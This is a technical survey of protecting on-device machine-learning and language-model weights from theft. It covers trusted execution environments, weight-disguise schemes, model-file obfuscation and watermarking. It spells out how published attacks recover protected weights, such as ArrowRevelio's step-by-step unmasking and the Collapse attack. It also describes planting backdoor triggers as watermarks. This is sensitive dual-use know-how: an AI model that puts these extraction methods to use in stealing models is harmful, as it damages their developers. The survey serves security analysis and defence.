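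*Android Virtualization Framework* (2022), a set of slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, shows that Google's early plans for the framework included machine learning and the protection of intellectual property. Each of the framework's virtual machines has a secret that Android cannot read. In Android 14, the phone derives this secret partly from the exact code in the virtual machine, so an altered copy gets a different secret and cannot decrypt what the original stored.

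ASGARD extends pKVM so that a protected virtual machine can use the neural processor. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine direct control of the neural processor and resets the processor between users. The chip vendor's driver and software run unmodified inside the virtual machine, which is a practical advantage over TrustZone. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, couldn't build their changes into the vendor's closed software and had to rely on a community project that had reverse-engineered it.

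Each time the neural processor reaches an operation it doesn't support, it interrupts the main processor. The interrupt goes to Android first, so the main processor must leave the virtual machine and come back. Moon and colleagues reduced the number of these round trips by grouping the unsupported operations together. For one small text-generating model, this cut the slowdown from 33.88% to 3.26%. One image model ran 1.36% faster than its unprotected version, because the grouping reduced its round trips from 13 to 2.

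| Design | How it protects memory | Tested on | Models | Slowdown against an unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | TrustZone regions that grow and shrink | Orange Pi 5 Plus | Language models, 1.1 to 8 billion weights | 5.2–28.3% before the first token, 1.3–4.9% afterwards |
| FlexServe | TrustZone plus a monitor that hides single pages | NanoPC-T6 | Language models, 1.7 to 8 billion weights | 0.57–6.29% after the first token |
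| ASGARD | Protected virtual machine | Android board with an RK3588S chip | Six small image and text models | Between 1.36% faster and 6.07% slower |

Moon and colleagues measured ASGARD's slowdowns on much smaller models. Its virtual machine had 512 MB of memory, and none of the four models whose memory use they plotted needed more than about 56 MB. The tests therefore don't show how well a virtual machine would handle gigabytes of weights on a phone with little free memory, the problem that TZ-LLM and FlexServe address. Wu and colleagues also say that a virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system.

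Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) would build a similar separation into the processor by adding another world, called the realm world, for protected virtual machines. Moon and colleagues mention that Siby and colleagues designed a way to protect models with CCA. They note that no CCA hardware existed at the time, so early experiments could not measure its speed on a real device. In November 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that phones still had no hardware for confidential virtual machines. They expect CCA to bring memory encryption too, which would help against attacks that read chilled memory. Google has prepared for CCA, since the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* already allows for protected virtual machines in the realm world.

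### Who can use trusted hardware today?

An independent app developer cannot run a model in any of these environments on customers' phones. The device maker controls TrustZone, and FlexServe, for example, assumes that the maker signs the trusted application that runs the model. Protected virtual machines require a permission that third-party apps cannot have, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework API*. Android 14 gave this permission only to privileged system apps, and Android 15 extended it to all preinstalled apps. Developers can grant it to their own app on a test phone, but not on customers' phones. Support for the framework is also optional, so some phones lack it.

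With Samsung's Knox service discontinued, ordinary developers are left with the hardware keystore, which protects only the model's key.

A phone maker is in a much better position because it could protect its own assistant with something like TZ-LLM, or arrange for a partner's preinstalled app to use a protected virtual machine. The same applies to a company that builds its own device, such as Tesla.

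The restriction has a security benefit. If any app could install programs in TrustZone, an attacker could too, and would then need only one flaw to reach the phone's most sensitive data. Protected virtual machines reduce this danger because each can access only its own memory. They are therefore the more plausible way to open trusted hardware to independent developers, but Google would have to change its permission rules first.

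### Flaws and attacks

Running a model in the secure world means trusting more code. TZ-LLM adds only 112 lines to the core of the secure operating system, which had about 17,000. But the trusted application also contains llama.cpp, a complete inference engine, which has to process prompts from apps that may be malicious. A serious bug in the engine could expose the weights. Wang and colleagues designed the system so that even then, the compromised model application could not read the memory of other trusted applications.

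Moon and colleagues added a little over 2,000 lines of code to a 12,000-line hypervisor. The virtual machine's image takes up 17.4 MB, even after they removed everything the model didn't need. The secure world remains just as critical with the hypervisor in place. The Android Open Source Project notes that current Android chips cannot function without TrustZone. Moon and colleagues also have to trust the software in the secure world, because on the processors they target it can read all normal-world memory, including the hypervisor's. A flaw in the secure world could therefore also expose a model in a virtual machine.

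All three designs depend on a secure start-up process to check that the trusted software is genuine before loading it. The voltage attack on Tesla's computer defeated this kind of check. An owner who could do the same to a phone might replace the trusted software and obtain the model's key, but would need laboratory equipment and a method that works on that phone's chip.

The trusted systems also reveal some information in normal use. Under TZ-LLM, software in the normal world can see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each job on the neural processor takes. Wang and colleagues say this may reveal the model's structure but not its weights. They know of no public case of anyone using such side channels to recover the weights of a language model on a device.

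*HyperTheft* (2024) shows that side channels can be more damaging on servers. It attacks models in TEEs that encrypt memory but let the untrusted host read the encrypted data. In the vulnerable form of encryption, writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted block, so the host can see when values repeat even though it can't decrypt them. HyperTheft trains a neural network to turn a record of these patterns into weights that behave much like the originals.

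The attack does not carry over directly to the phone designs described here. TrustZone and pKVM leave memory unencrypted and block the normal operating system from reading it, so malware would have no encrypted blocks to watch. The version numbers from the previous section would also defeat the attack, because they make repeated values look different. On a phone, the greater danger is a flaw that lets malware past the access controls, because the malware could then read the unencrypted weights.

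## Is it enough to shield part of the model?

The designs in the previous section keep every weight in protected memory, which takes gigabytes of that memory and new system software. A shielded partition needs much less. It runs the small or sensitive computations in the TEE and sends the large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work, to a fast accelerator outside the TEE. On phones, the device maker still has to allow the trusted part to run in the TEE.

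The device's owner can read everything the accelerator receives, so the weights sent there must be either useless to a thief or well disguised. Most recent designs rely on disguise, and researchers have broken several prominent ones.

### Hiding the inputs

A linear layer of a neural network multiplies a row of inputs *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. The TEE can hide *x* from the accelerator by adding a row of random numbers *r*:

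(*x* + *r*)*W* − *rW* = *xW*

The accelerator receives *x* + *r* and returns (*x* + *r*)*W*. The TEE subtracts *rW* to get *xW*, the correct result. Calculating *rW* takes as much work as the layer itself, but the TEE can do it in advance because neither *r* nor *W* depends on the user's input. It needs a new *r* each time, since anyone who saw two inputs masked with the same *r* could subtract one from the other and learn how they differ.

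Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, was the first system to combine this masking with a check on the accelerator's results, according to *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021). *From Models to Services* (2026) identifies the check as Freivalds' algorithm. To test whether *Y* equals *XW*, the TEE picks a random column vector *s* and compares *Ys* with *X*(*Ws*). This takes far fewer multiplications than recomputing *XW*, and a wrong result is very unlikely to pass.

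Slalom protects a user's data from an untrusted computer, but the accelerator still holds *W* in readable form. Slalom therefore does not stop a device's owner from copying the model.

A scheme that protects weights must also hide the values passed between layers. If a layer has *n* inputs, an attacker who sees its true outputs for *n* linearly independent input vectors can solve a set of linear equations for its weight matrix *W* without reading it.

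### Disguising the weights

The same trick looks possible for weights. The TEE could add a matrix of random numbers *R* to *W* and correct the result:

*x*(*W* + *R*) − *xR* = *xW*

However, the TEE can't prepare *xR* in advance because it doesn't know *x* until the user makes a request. Calculating *xR* then takes as long as calculating *xW*, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the TEE gains nothing by using the accelerator.

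Practical schemes use disguises with a simple structure that the TEE can undo with little computation. Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes rely on only four such disguises, alone or in combination.

| Disguise | What the TEE does to *W* | Work to correct the answer | Scheme that uses it | What the accelerator's owner still sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Puts the columns in a secret order | Moving numbers, no arithmetic | TransLinkGuard | Every column, unchanged |
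| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret factor | One division per output | TSQP | The direction of every column |
| Sparse mask | Changes a small fraction of the weights | One multiplication per changed weight | NNSplitter | Nearly all the weights |
| Low-rank mask | Adds *AB*ᵀ, where *A* and *B* have only a few columns | Two small matrix multiplications | LoRO | Everything outside a few directions |

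A small example shows what information about *W* remains after permutation and scaling. Suppose the columns of *W* are (3, 1) and (2, 4). The TEE doubles the first column, halves the second and swaps them, so the accelerator receives (1, 2) and (6, 2). For the input (2, 1), the right answer is (7, 8), but the accelerator returns (4, 14). The TEE swaps these numbers back and divides them by 2 and ½, which gives (7, 8).

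The disguised columns have new lengths and positions, but they still point in their original directions. In one column the second number is still twice the first, as in (2, 4), and in the other it is still a third of the first, as in (3, 1).

Suppose the developer made this model by fine-tuning a public one, or training it further on private data. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the public model's columns might be (3.2, 0.9) and (1.8, 4.1). The attacker compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two columns that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The disguised column (1, 2) scores 0.999 against the second public column and only 0.67 against the first, so it must be the second column of *W*. The attacker then rescales each disguised column to the length of its matching public column.

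| | Private column | Disguised column | Public column | Attacker's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | (6, 2) | (3.2, 0.9) | (3.15, 1.05) |
| Second | (2, 4) | (1, 2) | (1.8, 4.1) | (2.00, 4.00) |

Both estimates are closer to the private columns than the public columns are. The attack is easier on a real model, whose columns have hundreds of entries, because unrelated columns of that length usually score close to 0.

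### What a public relative gives the attacker

The simplest shielded partitions put some layers in the TEE and run the rest on the accelerator in readable form. *Amulet* lists three: Serdab shields the first layers, AegisDNN some in the middle and DarkneTZ the last ones. An attacker who has the public model the developer started from can copy the exposed layers, take the missing ones from the public model and train the combination briefly.

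Zhang, Gong and colleagues examined how public models help attackers in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024). According to Zhou and colleagues, the paper classified shielded partitions by which layers are in the TEE and attacked schemes that add masks. *Amulet* cites the paper for the finding that an attacker can recover disguised weights by exploiting the similarity between their distribution and that of a public model's weights. *Amulet* gives ShadowNet, which shuffles and scales the filters of image networks, as an example of a scheme whose disguised weights reveal information in this way.

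Their proposed defence, TEESlice, puts public layers on the accelerator, keeps small private slices of the model in the TEE, and encrypts the data that the public layers process. The accelerator then holds little that isn't already public, but the developer has to retrain the model in this divided form. *Amulet* reports that, on CIFAR-10 images, this retraining raised one classifier's accuracy from 82.18% to 84.72% and lowered another's from 95.27% to 93.45%.

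Disguise avoids this retraining, and its designers kept developing it for language models. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) then applied the comparison of directions to whole models. Its attack, ArrowMatch, exposed a weakness in five widely adopted defences, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). The attacker needs the public model, the disguised weights and a small set of examples labelled by querying the protected model. Matching directions reveals the order of the columns, and training on the examples corrects the columns' lengths. The defences had depended on a secret order and secret lengths being enough to hide the private weights.

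Zhou and colleagues later used the same comparison in a broader attack, which covered ten combinations of model and task across four models of 86 million to 1.5 billion weights. On average, the copies they made from weights disguised by TransLinkGuard were 90.6% accurate, and those from weights disguised by TSQP were 90.5% accurate. An attacker with the undisguised weights reached 91.1%, while one who ignored the disguised weights and trained the public model on the same few examples reached 62.5%.

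### ArrowCloak and the mask that every column shared

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions. It turns column *w*ᵢ into:

*p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

and then puts the columns in a secret order. The numbers *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ differ from column to column, while *v* is a secret mixture of the matrix's own columns and is the same throughout. This keeps the correction cheap, because the TEE has to calculate *xv* only once for each input row. It then subtracts the right multiple of *xv* from each output and divides by *p*ᵢ.

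Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did only slightly better than an attacker without the disguised weights. ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem of solving certain linear equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard and base encryption methods on it.

Liu and colleagues found that this argument fails. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, the designers had to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Instead, they rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to look like LWE, which doesn't prove this. The rewritten equations are also wrong. Converting the weights to whole numbers multiplies them by a large factor Δ, so the product of two converted matrices on one side of the equation grows by a factor of Δ², while the other side grows only by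 Δ. LWE also requires a random matrix and independent errors, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights.

A faulty proof doesn't make a scheme breakable, so Liu and colleagues also built an attack, called ArrowRevelio. It exploits the fact that every disguised column contains some multiple of the same *v*:

1. **Find the mask.** The attacker uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the directions in which a matrix's columns vary most. The strongest direction is almost exactly that of *v*.
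2. **Remove it.** The attacker deletes the part of every column that lies along this direction, in both the disguised and the public weights.
3. **Match the columns.** What remains of each disguised column again points almost the same way as its public partner. The attacker pairs them all at once, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity.
4. **Rebuild the weights.** For each pair, the attacker estimates *p*ᵢ and the amount of *v*, subtracts the mask from the disguised column and divides by *p*ᵢ.

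The attacker needs the exact public model the developer started from and a single copy of the disguised weights, but no queries or training data. In the three models where Liu and colleagues measured the first step, the estimated direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees. The table gives the results for four of the six protected models.

| Model and task | Columns matched | Original's score | Copy's score | Agreement between outputs |
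|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, classifying small pictures | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, judging whether reviews are positive | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, judging whether reviews are positive | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| Vision transformer, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The scores measure accuracy for the first three models and overlap with the correct outline for the fourth. The other two models were image generators, and their copies were less exact. In the sample emoji images, the main subject stayed the same but details such as accessories and backgrounds changed. The attack took about 12 seconds on BERT-base.

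ArrowCloak's designers checked whether the changes from fine-tuning looked like the random errors in LWE. Liu and colleagues therefore built a model whose changes were random, and still matched 99.9% of its columns. The designers' mistake was to disguise each column's direction without considering what the columns had in common.

An obvious fix is to use more mask directions. A mask of rank *r* has *r* directions, so the attacker has more to remove, but the TEE also has *r* times as much correction work to do. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, counting the arithmetic operations but not measuring the running time.

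| Mask directions | TEE's correction work, compared with running the protected layers itself | Copy gives the same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.05% |

The task has only two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than chance. But at that level of protection, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without an accelerator. The attacker could also still match 99.98% of the columns. The copy failed because so much of each weight column lay within the masked directions that the attacker could no longer separate the two.

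### Changing the disguise can help the attacker

Several schemes regularly replace the disguise so that an attacker can't collect many observations of the same one. Zhou and colleagues showed in September 2026 that this can backfire. They first proved that any affordable combination of the four disguises, however many times the TEE applies them, has the form:

(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

where *S* is a sparse mask, *L* a low-rank mask, *D* the scaling and Π the permutation. One attack on this form therefore covers every scheme built from these parts. Their attack, Collapse, assumes a device owner who records several disguised versions of the same weights. The owner also has the public model and labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training set.

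Collapse first works out which columns in two versions are the same. The attacker takes 32 columns from each version and calculates the rank of all 64 together, which is the number of independent directions among them. If each low-rank mask has rank 2 and both groups contain the same 32 original columns, the total rank is 36, with 32 from the columns and 2 from each mask. Each mismatched column adds one to the rank. The attacker swaps columns until the rank falls to 36, then tests them one at a time to find the exact pairs.

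With four matched versions, the attacker can isolate the low-rank masks. Two separate blocks of columns have different weights but the same mask directions, so the directions they share must come from the mask. The attacker removes it and compares the result with the public model to find the columns' order and the positions that the sparse mask probably changed. A short round of training corrects the remaining errors.

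The copies averaged 90.0% accuracy when all four disguises protected the original, and 90.3% for ArrowCloak, both close to the 91.1% that an attacker reaches with the undisguised weights. In a closer test on BERT-base, Collapse recovered the column order perfectly and found over 99% of the positions that the sparse mask had changed.

Zhou and colleagues also trained copies from the disguised weights without first undoing the disguise. These copies averaged about 40%, worse than copies that started from the public model. A designer who tried only this attack could easily conclude that the disguise was secure.

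These tests are limited because the researchers ran each combination of model and task only once and attacked the schemes' weight disguises without fully rebuilding every published system. Still, an attacker sees the disguised weights in all of these systems. Keeping one disguise permanently would not solve the problem either, since ArrowRevelio needs only one disguised version of the weights.

### Two newer defences

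Zhou and colleagues propose an extended disguise called *O*ext. Each column the accelerator sees is now a mixture of several original columns, two in their tests, so it no longer points in the direction of any one of them. The TEE mixes the rows as well, and changes the inputs to match:

(*xM*₁)(*M*₁⁻¹(*W* + *S* + *L*)*M*₂) = *x*(*W* + *S* + *L*)*M*₂

The mixing matrices *M*₁ and *M*₂ contain mostly zeros, so the TEE can apply and undo them cheaply.

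Copies made by Collapse from *O*ext-protected models were 62.2% accurate on average, about the same as copies made without the disguised weights, but the two differed widely in some cases. On one task, a copy of a language model with half a billion weights reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% without the disguised weights. That may be a leak, or it may be chance, since 51.2% is close to guessing on a task with two answers. For the image classifier, the copy scored 53.4%, well below the 68.4% reached without the disguised weights. Zhou and colleagues count this as even better protection, but a real attacker would ignore the disguised weights and get 68.4%.

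The only evidence for *O*ext comes from its designers, who ran Collapse against it without adapting the attack to it. They say this doesn't establish general security. ArrowCloak also defeated the attack it was designed to stop, but a new attack broke it about a year later.

*O*ext is also slow. One layer of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds in the researchers' prototype, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. If the other eleven layers took as long, the model would need about 11 seconds to process a single text. The accelerator's calculations took only about 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and the rest was spent disguising inputs, moving data and correcting answers, so a fast accelerator doesn't guarantee a fast partition. The prototype ran Python code inside the TEE, and a better implementation could be much faster.

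*Amulet* avoids most of this traffic. It disguises both sides of each weight matrix with dense random matrices, which mix every row and column with all the others:

(*PXQ*₁)(*Q*₁⁻¹*WQ*₂) = *P*(*XW*)*Q*₂

The accelerator multiplies the masked inputs *PXQ*₁ by the disguised weights *Q*₁⁻¹*WQ*₂. *Q*₁ and its inverse cancel, and the result is already masked in the form that the next layer takes as input. Data can therefore pass through the whole model and return to the TEE only at the end. Dense masks are practical here because the TEE applies them to the weights once, before anyone uses the model.

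Steps between the linear layers need special treatment. ReLU, for example, replaces each negative number with zero, which gives the wrong result if the mask has mixed the numbers together. *Amulet* temporarily replaces the mixture with a shuffle. It expands each value into a block of positive multiples and shuffles all of them to hide which is which from the accelerator. ReLU still works because multiplying a number by a positive factor gives the same result whether it is done before or after ReLU.

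On a laptop with an Nvidia graphics card, models protected by *Amulet* took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones. This was still 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the laptop's TEE. TZ-LLM from the previous section slowed text generation by less than 5% with the whole model in trusted hardware, but it was tested on a different device and with different models.

Protected models also take up more space. The smallest image model in the storage tests grew from 43 to 56 MB, and the largest from 223 to 677 MB. The TEE also has to prepare new random masks for each run, which took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model. The accuracy and speed tests used GPT-2 to classify sentences, which takes one run per sentence. A model that writes text needs a run for every token, so if each run required new masks, a 100-token answer would need about 72 seconds of preparation. The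 TEE could do some of this preparation while the device is idle.

*Amulet* has a stronger security argument than the earlier schemes. It offers proofs that what the attacker sees has zero mutual information with each layer's weights, so it doesn't reduce the attacker's uncertainty about them. It also argues that combining the layers reveals nothing more.

The published equations for language models cast doubt on the second claim. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, two of the disguised matrices are *N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*S* and *S*⁻¹*W*ₒ*N*, where *N* and *S* are secret masks. An attacker can multiply them:

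(*N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*S*)(*S*⁻¹*W*ₒ*N*) = *N*⁻¹(*W*ᵥ*W*ₒ)*N*

The mask *S* disappears. The remaining mask changes the individual numbers in *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ but not the sum of its diagonal entries, so the attacker learns that sum exactly. This is far from a copy of the model, but an attacker who has a related public model knows roughly what *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ should be and might be able to use that to estimate *N*.

The evaluation of *Amulet* compares the statistics of disguised and original weights but doesn't include an attempt to steal a model. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested it, so these studies include no independent attack on either of the two newer defences.

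An accelerator with its own TEE would make weight disguises unnecessary. *From Models to Services* reports that Nvidia's Hopper server processors run most language model queries with their TEE enabled at less than 7% overhead. Consumer devices generally lack such accelerators.

### What should a defence be compared with?

Storage protection in general is judged against an attacker whose only access to the model is through queries. That attacker can also download the most closely related public model, so a shielded partition should be judged by how much the exposed weights add to what the attacker can already do. Using an attacker who starts from nothing as the baseline makes both the theft and the defence look more important than they are.

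In tests by Zhou and colleagues, an attacker with the private weights scored 91.1%, while one with only the related public model scored 62.5%. Disguising the weights could protect at most that difference of about 29 percentage points. The real difference may be smaller, because the tests limited the attacker to 1% of the training data, and a device's owner can often send the model many more inputs and train on its answers.

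Before choosing a defence, a developer can test how much hiding the weights would help by fine-tuning the public model on as many of the private model's answers as a determined device owner could collect. If the fine-tuned model is nearly as good as the private one, hiding the weights by any method protects little of the private model's commercial value.

The attack needs a public model closely related to the protected one. Liu and colleagues tried ArrowRevelio with a version of GPT-2 that someone else had trained from scratch. This version had the same architecture as the model the protected one was built from, but the attack matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy was 51.8% accurate on a task with two possible answers. The quality of the column matches clearly showed which public model was the right one, so an attacker can try several candidates.

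A company that trains its own model and never publishes a close relative is therefore safer than one that fine-tunes a public model. A shared architecture alone, like that of Gemma 3n and Gemini Nano, would probably not be enough for this attack. But a scheme that keeps changing its masks can still reveal part of a model that has no public relative, because Collapse removes the low-rank masks before it uses the public model.

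## What can a developer do without trusted hardware?

An independent app developer usually cannot use a shielded partition, because the partition still needs a TEE, which the device maker controls. The developer can instead disguise the model, mark it so that copies are recognisable, or run the most valuable part on a server.

### Disguising the model file

The software for TensorFlow Lite, the most common model format on Android, calculates a model's answers but not the gradients that attackers use to design deceptive inputs. Gradients measure how much the output changes when each input number changes slightly.

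The software imposes this restriction, so an attacker can get around it by moving the weights to a format that supports gradients. REOM, the 2024 tool whose results Tsiatsikas and colleagues report, does this, and deceptive inputs succeeded far more often when attackers used it.

A converter has to recognise each operator, which is one step of the model's calculation, such as a convolution (sliding a small filter across an image). Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, describe a tool that makes operators unrecognisable. It rewrites both the model file and the software library that runs it, using five disguises:

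- It gives every operator a random name, so two convolutions in the same model have different names.
- It moves the weights from the model file into the library's compiled code.
- It replaces the layer sizes listed in the file with false ones.
- It adds false connections between layers.
- It adds extra layers that have no effect on the answer.

The modified library ignores the false information, so the disguised models gave exactly the same answers as the originals. The researchers tested ten models, two of them from Android apps. Without the disguises, each of three format converters worked on nine or ten of the models, and a tool that parses the file directly worked on all ten. A fifth tool found the matching public model for eight. All five tools failed against the combined disguises.

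Any one of the five disguises defeated the converters and the parser. These tools apparently stop at the first entry they don't recognise, so their failure is little evidence of how a person would fare. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still reverse-engineer the compiled library by hand, with considerable effort.

### Tracing the disguised model as it runs

A year later, some of the same researchers automated much of that effort with a tracing tool, described in *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The tool works because the library must use the real weights at run time. It uses each operator's random name to find the function that runs the operator, then adds code to that function to save the weights as they load.

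To detect fake layers, the tool makes each operator in turn pass its input through unchanged. If the model's final output stays the same, the operator is a decoy. The tool then identifies the remaining operators from the sizes of their inputs, outputs and weights, or by trying known operators until one gives the same result.

On ten models disguised by the earlier method, the tool recovered 98.76% of the weights and correctly separated real operators from decoys 99.89% of the time. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

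The defence proposed in the same paper, also called DynaMO, keeps some of the original weights from ever appearing. It multiplies one layer's weights by a random number *a* between 0 and 1, and divides a later layer's weights by *a*. The two changes cancel out, so the model needs no separate correction step that would reveal them. For example, if an input of 3 passes through weights of 2 and 5, the result is 3 × 2 × 5 = 30. With *a* = ½, the stored weights become 1 and 10, and the result is still 3 × 1 × 10 = 30.

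Many mobile models also replace negative values with 0 and cap large ones, often at 6. The disguise then works only if *a* is less than 1 and the later layer applies the cap again. If *a* is 1/2, an original value of 8 becomes 4, and the later layer doubles it back to 8 and caps it at 6, as in the original model. If *a* were 2, an original value of 4 would become 8, the first cap would cut it to 6, and the later layer would halve it to 3 instead of restoring the 4.

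Against DynaMO, the tracing tool recovered only 52.52% of the weights and misidentified nearly every decoy as a real operator. But Zhou and colleagues count a weight as recovered only if it matches the original to within 0.0001. In the example, a thief who copies 1 and 10 has neither original weight, but the copied model still gives the right answer. A complete copy is therefore still valuable, because the disguise preserves the model's accuracy. The thief would still have to identify the operators. The tool identified 57.60% of them, but one designed for this disguise might do better. An attacker with a closely related public model could also compare the directions of the two models' weights, which scaling doesn't change.

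### Replacing the model with a program

*Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) presents CustomDLCoder, a tool that removes the model file altogether. A general-purpose library contains several versions of each operator for different processors and number formats. CustomDLCoder copies the source code of only the versions the model needs and fills in the model's settings. Where a setting depends on the device, the tool tries the possible combinations until the new program's outputs match the original's on 100 random inputs. It then compiles everything, including the weights, into one program.

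They tested this on 11 models, including the language model GPT-2. The converters and the parser had no model file to open, and the search for a matching public model failed. A keyword search found none of the models, although it had found all 11 when ModelObfuscator disguised them.

| Method | Models tested | Running time | Working memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | 10 | About 1% longer on a PC | About 20% more | 3.2 to 59.8 MB more |
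| DynaMO | 10 | About 1% longer on a phone, 4% on a PC | About 28% more | Not reported |
| CustomDLCoder | 11 | About 24% shorter on a phone, 22% on a PC | 36% less on a phone, 69% on a PC | 52.2 MB on average, down from 94.0 MB |

ModelObfuscator takes up more space because the library needs a separate copy of an operator's code for every renamed layer. The generated programs are smaller and faster because they leave out unused code and don't interpret a model file. A developer might want this second method for its speed alone. The phone comparison is probably fairer, since the ordinary models ran from Python on the PC, which may have slowed them.

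The security of the generated programs is less certain. The weights are still in the program, which for GPT-2 was 308.9 MB, so an attacker could easily guess where to look. Zhou and colleagues did not test the programs against run-time tracing. They suggest disguising the generated code with standard software tools but did not test that either.

Attackers can also recover models from compiled code. In 2022 Chen, Khanpour, Liu and Yang published a method called NNReverse. According to *THEMIS*, it infers neural networks from binary code by learning to represent both the code's text and its structure. Zhou and colleagues left NNReverse out of their experiments because it works only on models compiled with TVM, a tool that turns models into low-level code for particular processors.

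An attacker could probably train a similar method on CustomDLCoder's output. The tool is public and takes its operators from TensorFlow Lite, which is open source, so the attacker could generate as many labelled examples as they needed.

### Is delaying a thief worthwhile?

All these disguises are limited because the device has to carry out the model's calculations, and whoever controls the device can observe them. *THEMIS* considers the theft of on-device models unsolvable in theory without protections such as TEEs. A thief may not need to remove the disguise, because they could copy the disguised model together with its modified library and call both from another app.

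The usual reply is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable, as long as it makes copying cost more than the copy is worth. Suppose it takes *d* hours to build a tool that defeats a disguise, and *t* hours to use it on one model. Copying *n* models then costs an average of:

*d*/*n* + *t* hours per model

A thief who wants one model has to do all of the work *d*, which may be more than adapting a public model would take. Someone who collects hundreds of models divides *d* among them, and once a working tool is public, *d* is close to zero for everyone else. For the tracing tool, *t* was at most 20 minutes.

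The protection on encrypted models can weaken over time as extraction tools improve. *THEMIS* found 21 encrypted models in apps from Google Play and tried to extract them with the run-time method of Sun and colleagues. The method recovered seven, and unusual protections stopped it on the other 14. With function tracing added, it recovered 19 of the 21.

The case for disguising a model is therefore strongest when the disguise barely slows the model and the model loses its value quickly. A 1% increase in running time is acceptable for stopping casual copying, and a developer who replaces a model every few months needs to delay a thief only that long. The case is much weaker for a liveness detection model that a supplier sells to dozens of apps, because one successful copy could justify months of a thief's work.

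### Marking a model to recognise copies

A developer who can't prevent copying can try to prove it afterwards with a watermark, a hidden mark in the model that lets its owner show where a copy came from. The owner may not be able to inspect a suspected copy's weights, because the thief can encrypt them. *THEMIS* therefore uses a mark that the owner can check by sending inputs to the suspected copy. The mark is a backdoor that makes the model give a chosen wrong label to pictures that contain a small trigger pattern.

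Developers normally add such a mark during training, but *THEMIS* is meant for app stores that want to protect models in finished apps. A store doesn't have the private training data, and TensorFlow Lite provides no gradients for adjusting the weights. The format also makes the finished model file read-only.

*THEMIS* gets around the read-only restriction by using the format's public specification, which lists every data structure a model file can contain. It generates code from the specification to read each structure into an editable form, then adds code that writes the edited structures back to a working model file. For models under 30 MB, this took less than 20 seconds on average.

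The mark itself can go into a single layer, usually the last. That layer turns a table of inputs *T*, with one row per picture, into a score for each possible label:

*Y* = *TW* + *b*

where *W* holds the layer's weights and *b* its biases (constants added to the scores). *THEMIS* runs pictures with the trigger through the model. For each one, it swaps the score of the correct label with that of the label chosen for the mark. This gives a new table of scores, *Y*′, and the weights that best produce it are:

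*W*′ = *T*⁺(*Y*′ − *b*)

*T*⁺ is the Moore–Penrose inverse, which gives the closest fit when no exact solution exists. The calculation takes one step and needs no gradients. If no suitable images are available, *THEMIS* builds a substitute set from a public collection of AI-generated images and uses the model's predictions as labels.

*THEMIS* watermarked the models in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%). It failed on the others because they blocked repackaging or it could not extract their models. An app counted as a success if it still ran and responded to the trigger, so the success rate does not show how accurate the watermarked models were on ordinary pictures.

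Separate tests on standard image sets suggest that the loss of accuracy from marking depends on the available data. Marking lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point with plenty of suitable pictures, but by 3.5 to 12.8 points with only synthetic ones. One of the real apps identifies skin cancer, and *THEMIS* had to mark its model without suitable pictures. When the trigger was added to a picture of a melanoma, the marked model misclassified it as a vascular lesion. Patients are unlikely to encounter the trigger by chance, but a general loss of accuracy would affect all of them.

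To check a suspected copy, the store sends it pictures with the trigger and counts how often it gives the marked label. *THEMIS* treats 40% as proof of copying, based on a comparison of 100 marked models with 100 clean ones. If a clean model mistakenly gave the marked label for 10% of such pictures, with each mistake independent of the others, the chance of its doing so for at least 8 of 20 pictures (40%) would be about 1 in 2,400. Real mistakes are rarely independent, so a store would want more pictures, and more varied ones.

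### Can a thief remove the mark?

*THEMIS* tested its marks against three attacks that train a substitute on the marked model's answers. The substitutes still gave the marked label for 82.6% to 93.7% of the trigger pictures, well above the threshold. This result is useful because file protection cannot prevent substitute training.

*THEMIS* did not test fine-tuning, which trains the copy further, or pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero. It argues that the read-only format, with no gradients, naturally inhibits both. But it also shows how to make the format writable, which is all that basic pruning requires, and REOM shows how to restore gradients. A thief could use both techniques, and the tests do not show whether the mark would survive. Replacing the last layer is also a common way to adapt a model to a new task. If the mark is only in that layer, a thief could remove it without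 knowing it was there.

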